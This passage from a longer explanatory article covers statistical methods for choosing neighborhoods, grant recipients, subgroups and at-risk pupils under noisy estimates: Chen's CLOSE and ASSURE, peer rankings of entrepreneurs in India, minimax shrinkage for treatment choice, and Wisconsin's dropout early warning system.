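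The mistake can also run the other way. Suppose the noisy tracts all have a true value of 1, while 80 of the precise tracts have a true value of 0 and the other 20 have 0.5. The plug-in rule again picks noisy tracts, which now average 1. Analysts often estimate the common mean by weighting each signal by 1/σ², which is efficient if quality and precision are unrelated. Here the weighting puts the mean at about 0.1, so every noisy tract gets an estimate near 0.1 and the city recommends the 20 precise tracts with a true value of 0.5. Their average is half that of the plug-in rule's picks and slightly below the 0.55 from a random draw.

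### Why better neighborhoods have noisier estimates

Real tracts resemble the second city more than the first. The Seattle program used the Opportunity Atlas, in which Raj Chetty and four co-authors estimate how children from each American tract fared as adults. One of its measures is the chance that a Black child whose parents were at the 25th percentile of national income reaches the top 20% as an adult. Tracts with many low-income Black families provide more data, so their estimates are more precise. These tracts also tend to be poorer and to have fewer children who move up. Low standard errors therefore go with low mobility. In *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, Chen finds clear evidence against the usual assumption that the two are unrelated.

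A tract in East Richmond, California, has a raw estimate about five percentage points higher than one in Englewood, New Jersey. Tracts with standard errors like East Richmond's also average about five points more than tracts with standard errors like Englewood's. Both gaps favor East Richmond, and both are large relative to the standard deviation of true values, which is only 3.7 points. But East Richmond's estimate is noisier, so standard shrinkage pulls it further toward the common mean and recommends Englewood.

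Precision dependence is common elsewhere and can be positive or negative. Chen gives several examples in slides from April 2024. Experienced teachers have taught more pupils and tend to be better, so more precise estimates go with higher value-added. Similarly, better hospitals attract more patients, so their quality is estimated more precisely. In collections of experiments, less precise estimates may go with larger effects, because researchers who expect a large effect can use a smaller sample.

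### How CLOSE works

Chen's remedy, published in *Econometrica* in March 2026, is to shrink each estimate toward the average for units with similar standard errors. The method is called CLOSE, for conditional location-scale empirical Bayes. It assumes that

θ = m(σ) + s(σ) × τ

where m(σ) is the average true value among units with standard error σ, s(σ) is the standard deviation of their true values, and τ has mean 0, variance 1 and the same distribution at every σ. The average and spread of true values can thus change with precision, but the shape of their distribution cannot.

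1. Estimate m(σ) and s(σ). Noise averages zero, so m(σ) is the average signal among units with standard errors near σ. The variance of those signals minus σ² gives s²(σ).
2. Put all units on a common scale by computing Z = (X − m(σ))/s(σ). Each Z is a noisy signal of τ, with standard error σ/s(σ), and τ is unrelated to precision.
3. Estimate the distribution of τ from the Z values with the NPMLE.
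4. Compute each unit's posterior mean for τ, multiply it by s(σ) and add m(σ).

A simpler version skips the third step and assumes that τ is normal. The posterior mean is then

λX + (1 − λ)m(σ), with λ = s²(σ)/(s²(σ) + σ²)

This is the ordinary shrinkage formula, except that the target and the prior variance now depend on the standard error. In the first city, the noisy tracts' signals average about 0 and have a variance of about 25, all of it from noise. CLOSE therefore sets the prior variance s² to roughly zero and gives every noisy tract an estimate near 0. In the second city, it gives the noisy tracts estimates near 1.

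Older fixes work only in special cases. Some analysts divide each signal by its standard error before shrinking, which is correct only if m is constant and s is proportional to σ. Efron and Morris's conversion of batting averages removes the automatic link between an average and its standard error. The conversion would not help if better hitters came to bat more often, because the number of at-bats would then predict ability.

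The extra flexibility has a price, because CLOSE has to estimate two curves as well as a prior. Chen proves that its regret in mean squared error, measured against the oracle Bayes rule, is at most

C(log n)^q × n^(−2p/(2p + 1))

where n is the number of units, p describes how smooth the two curves are, and C and q are constants. With p = 2 the regret falls roughly as n^(−4/5), compared with 1/n when precision and quality are unrelated. No other method can guarantee a faster rate under these assumptions, apart from the logarithms.

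Accurate posterior means also lead to good selections. If a rule picks m units out of n, the average true value of its picks falls short of the oracle Bayes rule's by at most 2√(n/m) times the square root of the regret in mean squared error. For a program that recommends a third of all tracts, the multiplier is about 3.5. The shortfall is small because a rule with accurate estimates misranks only tracts whose posterior means are nearly equal, and swapping one such tract for another barely changes the average.

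If the shape of the distribution does change with precision, the guarantee is much weaker, and the worst-case risk of an idealized CLOSE is only within some constant multiple of the best possible. Standard shrinkage does not meet this guarantee, but Chen points out that even predicting m(σ) for every tract and ignoring the tract's own signal would.

### Recommending a third of the tracts

Chen tested the rules on an enlarged version of the Seattle problem, covering up to 10,056 tracts in the 20 largest American commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market. The 15 measures cover three outcomes (average income percentile, the chance of reaching the top 20% and the chance of incarceration) for each of five groups of children from poor families. Each rule selects a third of the tracts in each zone, using only that zone's data.

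Judging the selected tracts by the estimates that put them on the list would reward the winner's curse. Ideally an analyst would split the children in each tract in two, choose tracts with one part and score them with the other, but the individual records are not public. Chen imitates the split by drawing a standard normal number W for each tract and computing

X₁ = X + σW/3 and X₂ = X − 3σW

X₁ and X₂ both have mean θ. Their covariance is σ² − σ² = 0, and since they are jointly normal, they are independent. X₁ is as noisy as an estimate from 90% of the children, and X₂ is as noisy as one from the other 10%. Each rule is used to choose tracts from X₁, and the average X₂ of the chosen tracts is an unbiased estimate of their average true value. Chen repeated this 1,000 times. The procedure, called the coupled bootstrap, requires normal noise with known standard errors but does not rely on any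 of CLOSE's assumptions about true values.

Following the Seattle team, Chen also ran versions that use tract characteristics such as poverty, education and parents' incomes. These versions predict each estimate from the characteristics, shrink the difference between the estimate and the prediction, and add the prediction back. The table gives the average true value of the selected tracts, in income percentiles for the first three rows and percent for the rest.

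| Measure | Plug-in | Standard shrinkage, no characteristics | CLOSE, no characteristics | Standard shrinkage, with characteristics | CLOSE, with characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income percentile, all children | 47.31 | 47.21 | 47.37 | 47.45 | 47.45 |
| Income percentile, Black children | 38.07 | 36.99 | 38.74 | 38.23 | 38.65 |
| Income percentile, Black men | 34.57 | 33.63 | 35.52 | 34.78 | 35.41 |
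| Reaching the top 20%, white children | 21.93 | 21.59 | 22.47 | 23.19 | 23.51 |
| Reaching the top 20%, Black children | 7.80 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 6.77 | 10.20 |
| Incarceration, white children | 2.30 | 1.13 | 3.34 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| Incarceration, Black children | 5.78 | 4.65 | 7.37 | 5.79 | 8.21 |

Higher is better in every row, including the last two, where the aim is to find high-incarceration tracts and help families leave them.

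Without tract characteristics, standard shrinkage does worse than the plug-in rule on 14 of the 15 measures. With these characteristics, it still does worse on four: reaching the top 20% for Black children and for Black men, and incarceration for white children and for white men. CLOSE with characteristics does better than the plug-in rule on all 15 measures, and better than standard shrinkage on all but two, where it trails by no more than 0.04 percentile points.

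CLOSE and standard shrinkage perform equally well on the measure in the first row, which the Seattle program used. Precision dependence is mild for that measure once the analyst has accounted for tract characteristics, so the program would not have done better with CLOSE. CLOSE's advantage over standard shrinkage is larger for Black children, at about 0.4 percentile points of adult income, and for Black men, at about 0.6. Chen values a percentile point at roughly $1,000 a year, so these gains are worth $400 to $600 a year.

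Chen (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that about half of the Seattle participants were Black. It finds that the estimates for Black children, though noisier, are a better guide to where those children do well than the estimates for all children. However, a program that gave families different lists of neighborhoods by race could face legal and ethical objections.

The 2024 version also compares the rules with choosing tracts at random, without using data. Across the 15 measures, CLOSE's gain over standard shrinkage is, at the median, 25% as large as standard shrinkage's gain over random choice. On six measures, CLOSE's gain is the larger one. For Black children reaching the top 20%, it is 212% as large in the April 2024 slides, which implies that randomly chosen tracts average about 5.7%. Standard shrinkage without tract characteristics scored only 4.57% in the 2026 version,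 so it apparently did worse than random choice. The same calculation for incarceration among white children gives about 1.7% for random choice, compared with 1.13% for standard shrinkage. Chen does not make this comparison, and the figures come from two versions of the study, but the gaps are too wide to be explained by rounding.

The likely cause is the same as in the second city. Chen followed the Seattle team in weighting signals by 1/σ² to estimate the common mean, so the estimate depends mostly on the most precise tracts, which tend to have low mobility. In simulations modeled on the Atlas, this made standard shrinkage without characteristics worse than the raw estimates on several measures, even in mean squared error. This does not contradict the James-Stein theorem, which does not cover this form of shrinkage when standard errors are unequal.

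In those simulations, most of CLOSE's gain over standard shrinkage came from shrinking toward the right target. The shape of the prior added little, as with the forecasts of teachers' later results. The oracle Bayes rule is known in the simulations, so Chen could compute what share of its improvement over the raw estimates each method achieved. With tract characteristics, the median share was 72% for standard shrinkage, 81% for the NPMLE with a common prior, 93% for CLOSE with a normal prior and 95% for the full version. Even a version of CLOSE that forces m(σ) to be a straight line in log σ reached 89%.

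Better use of tract characteristics can help as much as using CLOSE. In a further test, Chen ranked all the tracts together instead of zone by zone. For Black children reaching the top 20%, the tracts CLOSE selected averaged 10.0% with the simple adjustment for characteristics and 12.0% with curves that let each characteristic have a nonlinear effect. With the same curves but without the standard error, the average was 8.7%. But once the model included the curves, only 22% of tracts had a positive estimate of s². For the rest, the posterior mean was the prediction from the tract's characteristics and standard error, so the outcomes of the tract's own children affected it only through their part in fitting the model.

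Some of these zeros may come from inaccurate standard errors. On many measures, the raw estimates for the noisier tracts vary less than their published standard errors imply, and the difference is larger than chance would explain. If those standard errors are too large, CLOSE shrinks the estimates too much, and the coupled bootstrap would not be a reliable test because it uses the same standard errors.

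These scores describe children who grew up in a tract. A family that moves there would gain as much only if the tract itself caused the difference in outcomes. Chen cites evidence that the Atlas measures predict such causal effects, but does not test this in the exercise.

### Estimating the payoff of a rule directly

CLOSE is designed to estimate every tract's true value accurately, then select tracts using those estimates. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Selection Decisions*, instead estimate the payoffs of selection rules and look for the rule with the highest estimated payoff. In their problem, the number of places isn't fixed, and an amount k is subtracted from the payoff for each unit selected. For neighborhoods, k could be the level of mobility at which a city is indifferent between encouraging a family to move to a tract and not encouraging it.

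The more accurate of two rules can have the lower payoff. In the earlier example, 90% of teachers have a true value of 0 and 10% have −3, with σ = 1. Suppose a district can replace a teacher with an average one, worth 0, at a cost of 1.5. If it uses the amount of linear shrinkage that minimizes squared error, it will replace teachers whose signal is below −2.98. This catches 51% of the weak teachers, for a net gain of 0.074 per teacher employed. A cutoff of −2.23 catches 78% of them and raises the net gain to 0.100, after subtracting the cost of wrongly replacing some ordinary teachers. A different amount of linear shrinkage would have produced that cutoff, but with a higher squared error.

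The district cannot observe these payoffs, but when everyone has the same standard error it can estimate them from Tweedie's formula, as it could the gain from dismissing low-rated teachers. For a rule that selects everyone with a signal above t,

true payoff = apparent payoff − σ² × f(t)

The apparent payoff treats signals as if they were true values, and f(t) is the density of signals at the cutoff. The second term corrects for the winner's curse. In the enrollment example, where the cost was 1 and σ was 2, the plug-in rule had an apparent payoff of 0.480. The density at its cutoff is 0.161, so the correction is 4 × 0.161 ≈ 0.646 and the true payoff is −0.166. At a cutoff of 5, the apparent payoff is 0.061 and the correction is 0.059, so the true payoff is 0.002, which matches the oracle's. An agency could have found this better cutoff with the same calculation, without estimating a prior.

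The difficulty is that f(t) is a density at a single point, and a finite sample has few signals exactly there. Stein's unbiased risk estimate avoids this problem because it deals with smooth rules, whereas a selection rule jumps from no to yes at the cutoff. Chen and colleagues replace the jump with a steep smooth curve F, whose slope is F′, and estimate the payoff by averaging

(X − k) × F((X − t)/σ) − σ × F′((X − t)/σ)

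over all units. Each unit can have its own σ, k and t. The smoothing introduces a small bias, and no exactly unbiased estimate of the payoff exists, so they call the method ASSURE, for "almost SURE". With their recommended curve, the error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. Another choice of curve is equivalent to averaging over endless repetitions of the coupled bootstrap, but its error shrinks more slowly.

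To use ASSURE, an analyst picks a family of rules and searches it for the highest estimated payoff. One family adds the same amount to every unit's cutoff. Another sets the cutoff at k + βσ, which amounts to selecting units whose p-values fall below some threshold. A third uses the cutoffs implied by CLOSE with a normal prior:

t = k + (σ²/s²(σ)) × (k − m(σ))

If typical tracts with a given standard error are worth less than the cost, the cutoff rises above k, and it rises more when the signals are noisier. If they are worth more, the cutoff falls below k. ASSURE chooses the curves m and s that give the best selections, instead of fitting them to the data and plugging them in.

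The guarantee treats the true values as fixed, so it holds even if CLOSE's model of them is wrong. As the number of units grows, ASSURE's regret relative to the best rule in the chosen family approaches zero at nearly the fastest possible rate. If the family includes the plug-in rule, ASSURE will do at least about as well as that rule in large samples. Neither standard shrinkage nor CLOSE has this guarantee when its model is wrong. But if the family is poor, even its best rule may perform much worse than the oracle Bayes rule. ASSURE also depends on normal noise, although small departures from normality reduce its accuracy only gradually.

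Chen and colleagues apply ASSURE to choosing census tracts, identifying employers that discriminate, and evaluating the p-value rules that technology companies use to decide which product changes to adopt after an experiment. A company that adopts every change with a one-sided p-value below 0.05 is using a cutoff of k + 1.64σ. It can use ASSURE to estimate from its past experiments whether a stricter or looser cutoff would have produced better results.

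### How sure a city can be of its list

CLOSE and ASSURE each produce one list of tracts, but other priors that fit the data equally well could produce different lists. A prior with little spread favors tracts with precise estimates, while a prior in which noisily measured tracts tend to be better may favor tracts with high, noisy estimates. Petrou-Zeniou asks which choices the oracle Bayes rule would make under every prior that the data cannot reject.

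This requires a range for each tract's posterior mean. Separate 95% ranges are not enough, because a ranking compares hundreds of tracts at once and some of the ranges will miss. Petrou-Zeniou therefore builds ranges that all hold together with 95% confidence, using a convenient property of posterior means. The posterior mean at signal x equals some number c exactly when

∫ (θ − c) φ((x − θ)/σ) dG(θ) = 0

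where φ is the standard normal density. The left side is linear in the unknown prior G, which makes the equation much easier to test than a statement about the whole distribution. The method tests every candidate c at every signal, limits the chance of even one false rejection, and keeps the values that survive.

For Seattle, the method can confidently place 9% of tracts on the oracle's list and 44% off it, leaving 47% in doubt. The oracle recommends a third of all tracts, so the method can confidently identify only about a quarter of the tracts on its list. The rest must be among those in doubt.

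The evidence for the list as a whole is stronger. Even at the lower confidence bound, the posterior means of the recommended tracts exceed those of the others by about five percentile points of adult income, or roughly $5,000 a year at Chen's conversion rate. A city can therefore be fairly sure that the tracts on its list are much better on average than the rest, even if it can't be sure that any particular tract near the cutoff belongs on it.

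These statements are about the oracle Bayes rule. Petrou-Zeniou cites earlier studies that tried to work out which neighborhoods the perfect-information rule would choose and found the Atlas estimates too noisy to learn much about it.

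## Choosing which entrepreneurs should get a grant

A lender to small businesses wants to find the owners who would gain most from the money. J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs* notes that lenders often lack the information to do this. *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) tests whether the owners' neighbors have it.

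The experiment covered 1,345 owners of small informal businesses in Amravati, India. The researchers put neighboring owners into groups of five or six and asked them to rank one another on future business outcomes, including profits and the return each would earn on extra capital. They then gave a random third of the owners a grant of 6,000 rupees, about $100.

Extra capital earned an average of 9.4% a month, but between 24% and 30% for owners whom their peers ranked in the top third. In a working paper of the same title, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) could not rule out a return of zero for the other owners. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found one coding error, which did not change the conclusions. According to VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India*, choosing recipients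 by these rankings would have more than tripled the business growth that random grants produced.

The rankings are less trustworthy when money depends on them. When the researchers told half of the respondents that their answers would influence who got grants, those respondents distorted their reports. Simple incentives for honesty corrected the problem.

### Adding a noisy proxy to observed traits

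Each owner's ranking score is the share of peers who placed that owner in the top quarter, averaged over the outcomes. The score is a noisy proxy for business skill because most owners had only four peers rating them. In *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?*, Opocher (2026) asks when a lender should use such a proxy rather than rely only on observed traits such as age and education.

Opocher measures regret against an oracle who observes skill exactly and knows how the gain from a grant depends on it. If the traits-only rules under consideration are flexible enough, the worst-case regret of the rule learned from an experiment is at most

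traits only: c₁√(v/n) + H

with the proxy: c₁√(v′/n) + c₂r

Here n is the number of people in the experiment. H measures how much the gain from a grant varies among people with the same observed traits, and r is the root mean squared error of the proxy. v and v′ are the complexities of the two sets of rules, and v′ is normally larger because the lender has one more cutoff to learn. The constant c₂ is larger when many people are close to the cutoff, where a small error changes the decision.

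Opocher also proves that no traits-only rule can guarantee a regret below c₃√(v/n) + c₄H. The proxy therefore does at least as well in the worst case if

c₄H ≥ (c₁√v′ − c₃√v)/√n + c₂r

Using the proxy helps if the hidden variation in gains outweighs both the loss from learning a more complex rule and the proxy's error, and it may help even if this condition fails. With unlimited data, a lender with the proxy would do at least as well as one without it, provided the lender could set the cutoff low enough to exclude nobody. Noise alone is no reason to discard a proxy, because the risk comes from learning how to use it from a small sample.

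### What the rankings add

A lender cannot check the condition directly, because H and the constants are unknown, so Opocher compares the rules on data. The traits-only rule gives a grant to every owner above one cutoff for age and another for education. The other rule adds a cutoff for the peer ranking. Opocher repeatedly splits the owners at random, uses about 60% of them to find the cutoffs with the highest estimated profits, and tests those cutoffs on the rest. The cutoffs depend on how owners with each noisy ranking fared, so the rankings need no separate shrinkage. The lender would need new cutoffs if it later used fewer rankers or if the rankers became less honest.

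The table shows averages over 2,000 splits, without subtracting the cost of the grants.

| Rule | Gain in profits over no grants | Splits with lower profits than no grants |
|---|---|---|
| Grants at random | 3.8% | 32% |
| Age and education | 5.4% | 22% |
| Age, education and peer ranking | 8.5% | 14% |

The rankings add about 3% to total profits. This figure isn't directly comparable to the tripling VoxDev reports, because the two have different bases. Counting only the extra profit from the grants, the rule that uses rankings gains more than twice as much as giving grants at random. The last column probably overstates the risk of harm, because chance differences among the 529 owners in each test group can make even a good rule look harmful.

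Giving everyone a grant is another rule that uses no data, and it is harder to beat. Opocher's review of decision theory compares it, on a single split of the data, with a targeting rule that uses age and peer ranking. Targeting gives grants to a quarter of the owners and raises average profits by 1,021 rupees (standard error 473). Giving everyone a grant raises them by 1,292 rupees (standard error 683). The difference is well within sampling error, but targeting costs a quarter as much.

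Each grant raises measured profits by about 4,080 rupees for the targeted owners and 360 for the others. On these estimates, targeting beats both no-data rules if the gain needed to justify a grant lies between those two figures. The 4,080 is probably too high, because the gain from targeting is 24% in this split, while the similar rule in the table averaged 8.5% over 2,000 splits.

### More rankings or more entrepreneurs

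A lender planning a new experiment can spend its budget on more rankings per owner or on more owners. If t peers rate each owner independently, the proxy's error is at most

b + m/√t

where m is the size of the random error in one rating and b is the bias that the raters share. Going from one rater to four halves the random part. It does nothing about b, so extra raters don't help if they all favor the same popular neighbor.

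With the number of owners fixed, Opocher finds that one rater adds 1.1% to profits over the traits-only rule, two add 2.1% and four add 3.4%. Five add 3.1%, but only 37 owners had five peers rating them, so the drop is probably noise.

Opocher then assumes that including an owner costs 0.75 and each ranking costs 0.25. With a budget of 600, the best design has 480 owners with two rankings each. The rule learned from this design earns about 2% more than a traits-only rule learned from 794 owners. With a budget of 1,000 or more, four rankings per owner are best. If a ranking costs more than an additional owner, two rankings per owner are best at every budget.

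The dataset has only 794 owners available for learning, so the traits-only design could not use a budget above about 600, and we cannot tell from the results how well a much larger experiment without rankings would do. The assumed prices may overstate the cost of rankings relative to adding owners. When a third of participants receive 6,000 rupees, each additional owner costs an average of 2,000 rupees in grants alone, probably far more than several rankings.

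### Deciding subgroup by subgroup

Another way to use an experiment is to divide people into subgroups and estimate the treatment's effect in each. The conditional empirical success rule, which Charles Manski proposed in 2004, treats a subgroup if its own estimated effect is positive after costs. This is the plug-in rule for subgroups. The pooling rule treats everyone if the average of the estimates is positive and nobody otherwise.

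Ishihara and Kurisu (2024), in *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice*, propose a rule between the two. It treats a subgroup if

w × (its own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average estimate) ≥ 0

With w = 1 this is the conditional empirical success rule, and with w = 0 it is pooling. To choose w, the planner must state a limit κ on how far any subgroup's true effect can be from the average effect. Ishihara and Kurisu then pick the w that minimizes

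s(w) × η((1 − w)κ/s(w))

where s(w) is the standard error of the weighted estimate and η(a) is the largest value of tΦ(a − t) for any t. Here t is the size of the true effect in standard errors, and Φ(a − t) is the chance of a wrong decision when shrinkage has biased the estimate by a standard errors in the wrong direction. A lower w reduces the noise but allows more bias. The formula is an upper bound on the subgroup's regret against the perfect-information rule.

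The aim is to keep maximum regret low. Maximum regret is the regret under the least favorable true effects that κ allows, and a minimax regret rule makes it as small as possible. Ishihara and Kurisu's rule only approximates a minimax regret rule, because they minimize the upper bound on maximum regret instead of maximum regret itself.

Suppose there are ten subgroups of equal size, and each estimated effect has a standard error of $1,000. The maximum regrets per person are:

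| Limit κ | Conditional empirical success | Pooling | Shrinkage | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $170 | $54 | $55 | 0.06 |
| $350 | $170 | $175 | $136 | 0.41 |
| $1,000 | $170 | $500 | $170 | 1 |

The conditional empirical success rule does worst when every true effect is about $750 in size. It then makes the wrong decision 22.6% of the time, and each mistake costs about $750. Mistakes about smaller effects cost less, and larger effects are easier to detect. Pooling does worst at the two higher limits when half the subgroups gain κ and the other half lose κ, because any single decision for everyone is wrong for half of them.

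Pooling is best when subgroups are nearly alike, although shrinkage comes within about a dollar of it. At the middle limit, shrinkage's maximum regret is about 20% lower than either alternative's. At the highest limit, shrinkage becomes the conditional empirical success rule. Ishihara and Kurisu prove that, for a very large number of equally noisy subgroups, shrinkage is strictly better than both alternatives whenever κ is between 0.34 and 0.75 standard errors.

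The planner has to choose κ because it can't be estimated reliably from the data. When standard errors are equal, shrinkage does no worse than the conditional empirical success rule even if the planner sets κ too high. Setting κ 20% too low could raise the maximum regret to at most 1.5 times that rule's, though the maximum regret fell in Ishihara and Kurisu's numerical examples.

They apply the rule to an American job-training experiment, with 24 subgroups defined by race, sex, marital status and recent work. After subtracting a cost of $774 per person, the estimated effects on 30 months of earnings average $541, so the pooling rule assigns everyone to training. The conditional empirical success rule excludes every subgroup with a negative estimate. Shrinkage reverses some of those exclusions when κ is $500 but none when it is $1,000.

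### The worst case and the average can disagree

Minimizing maximum regret protects a planner who doesn't know which true effects are likely. A Bayesian planner averages over a prior and may prefer a very different rule. Suppose, again with a standard error of $1,000, that each subgroup is equally likely to gain $900 or lose $100. The oracle Bayes rule for this prior treats a subgroup unless its estimate is below about −$1,800, because the possible gain is nine times the possible loss.

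| Rule | Average regret under the prior | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional empirical success | $106 | $170 |
| Oracle Bayes | $49 | about $930 |

If the prior is right, the Bayes rule has less than half the regret of the other rule. But if every subgroup loses about $1,550, the Bayes rule still treats them most of the time. A planner who trusts the prior should choose the Bayes rule, while one who thinks the prior could be badly wrong has reason to choose the other rule despite its higher average regret.

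Empirical Bayes and the minimax approach conflict in the same way on the job-training data. The 24 estimates span $7,489, while noise alone would typically produce a span of about $10,000. An empirical Bayes analyst would find no sign of real differences between subgroups, shrink the estimates almost completely and probably train everyone. The minimax approach with κ set to $1,000 acts on each subgroup's estimate, because the data do not rule out real differences of that size.

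Minimax regret can even lead to a rule that doesn't use the data. Opocher's review describes a 2009 result by Jörg Stoye for a trait that takes a continuous range of values, so that no two people share one. If effects can differ without limit from one value to the next, other people's outcomes provide no information about a new person in the worst case. The minimax rule is then to treat each person with probability one half, whatever the experiment's results. Stoye later showed that limiting how much effects can differ makes pooling optimal in some cases. Opocher notes the common criticism that the worst case is often an implausible population.

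Requiring statistical significance is a much more lopsided choice. None of the 24 job-training estimates is significant at the 95% level, so a planner who required it would train nobody. The review also cites Aleksey Tetenov's finding that a one-sided 5% test is the minimax rule for a planner who weighs regret from adopting a harmful treatment about 102 times as heavily as regret from rejecting a beneficial one.

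### When there are too few places

The subgroup rules put no limit on how many people the planner can treat. With a fixed number of places, treating one subgroup means turning others away. *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules Under Capacity Constraints* (Sunada and Izumi, 2025) compares two ways of filling the places. The plug-in rule ranks people by the benefit predicted from a model's estimated parameters and fills the places from the top. The Bayes rule ranks them by their average benefit over the posterior distribution of those parameters.

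Both rules provably have the lowest possible average regret in large samples when the benefit changes smoothly with the parameters. Regret is measured against a planner who knows the parameters and has the same number of places. The average is taken over a prior, so the result does not guarantee the lowest maximum regret.

When the benefit has a kink, only the Bayes rule is sure to keep this property. Sunada and Izumi give the example of a planner who worries that the experiment's participants differ from the people to be treated. The planner therefore subtracts a safety margin from each predicted outcome, but never goes below the lowest possible outcome. Suppose a person's benefit is b when b is positive and zero otherwise. For Ana, the estimate of b is −0.1 with a standard error of 1. For Ben, it is 0.2 with almost no error. Under the plug-in rule, treatment is worth 0 for Ana and 0.2 for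 Ben, so the planner treats Ben. Under the Bayes rule with a flat prior, treatment is worth 0.35 for Ana, because b may well be large and the benefit cannot be negative, so the planner treats Ana instead.

In simulations with places for 75% of the population, the Bayes rule had clearly lower regret with a sample of 200, whether or not the benefit had a kink. With a sample of 500, the two rules had nearly equal regret when the benefit was smooth, but the Bayes rule still had lower regret when the benefit had a kink.

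Sunada and Izumi also apply both rules to data on 3,541 pupils from a Colombian program that awarded private-school vouchers by lottery. When half the pupils can get vouchers and the benefit is smooth, the two rules choose the same children. In the model, a voucher raises every pupil's underlying math score by the same amount, about 2 points, but all scores below a cutoff count as equal to the cutoff. Younger pupils and girls are more likely to score above the cutoff, so more of their improvement counts and the rules favor them.

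With a kinked benefit, the plug-in rule gives vouchers to girls up to age 12 and boys up to 11. It predicts no measurable benefit for anyone else, so it assigns the remaining vouchers at random. Under the Bayes rule, the expected benefit for 12-year-old boys is still positive, so they get the remaining vouchers.

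## Predicting school dropout in Wisconsin

In the cases so far, agencies got worse results because they treated noisy predictions as exact. Wisconsin's predictions of which pupils will fail to graduate have a different weakness. They rank pupils well, but much of the information in them is already in each school's averages.

About 90% of Wisconsin's pupils finish high school on time, but in 2019–20 the rate was over 94% for white pupils and 75% for Black pupils. In 2012 the state's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to narrow such gaps and raise graduation rates overall. Its models used more than 40 facts, including test scores, attendance, family income and school size, to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating on time.

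DEWS labeled a pupil high risk if this estimate plus a margin of about 0.03 was below 0.785, and low risk if the estimate minus the margin was above 0.785. It labeled everyone in between moderate risk. About 11% of pupils were labeled high risk and 6% moderate. The department advised schools to help the high-risk pupils first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department did not prescribe how to help them or systematically record what schools did.

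### Accurate rankings, uncertain benefits

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the risk scores of about 215,000 eighth graders with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils did, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of high-risk pupils. A randomly chosen pupil who did not graduate on time had an 80% chance of having a worse score than a randomly chosen pupil who did.

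DEWS underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. This does little harm when schools use only the ranking, but the error was larger for white pupils, which affects the ranking. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-white pupils had scores closer to 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have helped the white pupils first, although both groups were equally at risk.

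To find out whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just on either side of each cutoff, who were nearly identical except for their label. They estimated that labeling a pupil high risk instead of moderate risk raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Labeling a pupil moderate risk instead of low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The data are therefore consistent with a useful effect or none. When they included pupils up to twice as far from the cutoff, the larger estimate fell to 2.4 points.

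This method measures the effect of the risk label, not of DEWS as a whole. If schools gave the same help to moderate- and high-risk pupils, comparing the two groups would show no effect even if the help worked. But randomized trials of similar systems elsewhere have also been disappointing. One trial, in 73 Midwestern schools, found slightly less chronic absenteeism after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

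### Individual scores or school averages

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. They trained two new models on the same pupils. One used all the available data, and the other used only facts about a pupil's school, year group and district, so everyone in the same year at the same school got the same score. They tested both models on about 40,000 other pupils and looked at the 11% with the highest predicted risk under each.

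The on-time graduation rate was 61% in the group chosen with individual information and 68% in the group chosen without it. Suppose extra help raises any pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless the pupil is already almost certain to graduate. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so helping 11% of them would produce about 360 more graduates under either model. Choosing the same number of pupils at random would produce at most about 240, because most pupils are at low risk and have little room to improve.

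The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that help adds the same 5 points for everyone. If help instead prevents a fixed share of failures to graduate on time, its effect is proportional to risk. Using the individual model to choose pupils would then add about 22% more graduates than choosing by school, because 39% of the individual model's group would otherwise fail to graduate on time, compared with 32% of the school-based group. The evaluation can't show which assumption is better, because it measured effects only near the cutoffs. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that pupils in the school-based group may even respond better to help, since they have higher test scores and attendance.

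Individual scores add little when pupils in the same school face similar risks. The variation in risk across a state has two parts:

variance of risk = variance between schools + average variance within schools

School averages capture the variation in dropout between schools, so even perfect individual predictions could explain only the remaining variation, among pupils within the same school. In Wisconsin, adding individual information to the school-based model reduced its squared error by just 9.6%. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the pupils who leave without a diploma.

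This differs from the problem in Ethiopia, where acting on noisy predictions of consumption did worse than paying nobody. Shrinkage can reduce the harm from noise, but it cannot make a redundant prediction useful. School-based targeting also differs from a no-data rule, such as choosing pupils at random, because it uses a lot of data about schools.

### At-risk pupils in better schools

School-based targeting overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10% of the pupils in the test fell outside the school-based model's high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. That is almost as many pupils as the high-risk group contained. Perdomo and colleagues respond that these pupils attend schools with more resources and fewer pupils at risk, so staff are more likely to have time for them. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

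Targeting schools allows help that cannot be assigned by individual score, such as smaller classes and better buildings. It also avoids singling out children. The Markup's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, who attended Milwaukee's public schools and objected that DEWS labels children as high risk without giving them a chance.

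### When predictions are worth their price

The Wisconsin comparison ignores the cost of making predictions. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, include it in a model with these assumptions:

- Each person has a level of welfare between 0 and 1. Treatment raises it by a fixed amount δ, but never above 1, so people who start above 1 − δ gain less than the full amount.
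- An agency that targets individuals pays a price p for predictions and spends the rest of its budget, B, on the people with the lowest predicted welfare. The predictions may even be perfect.
- An agency that targets groups knows at no cost what share of each group is above 1 − δ. It treats the groups where this share is lowest.
- Staff within each group may be able to leave out some of its best-off members.

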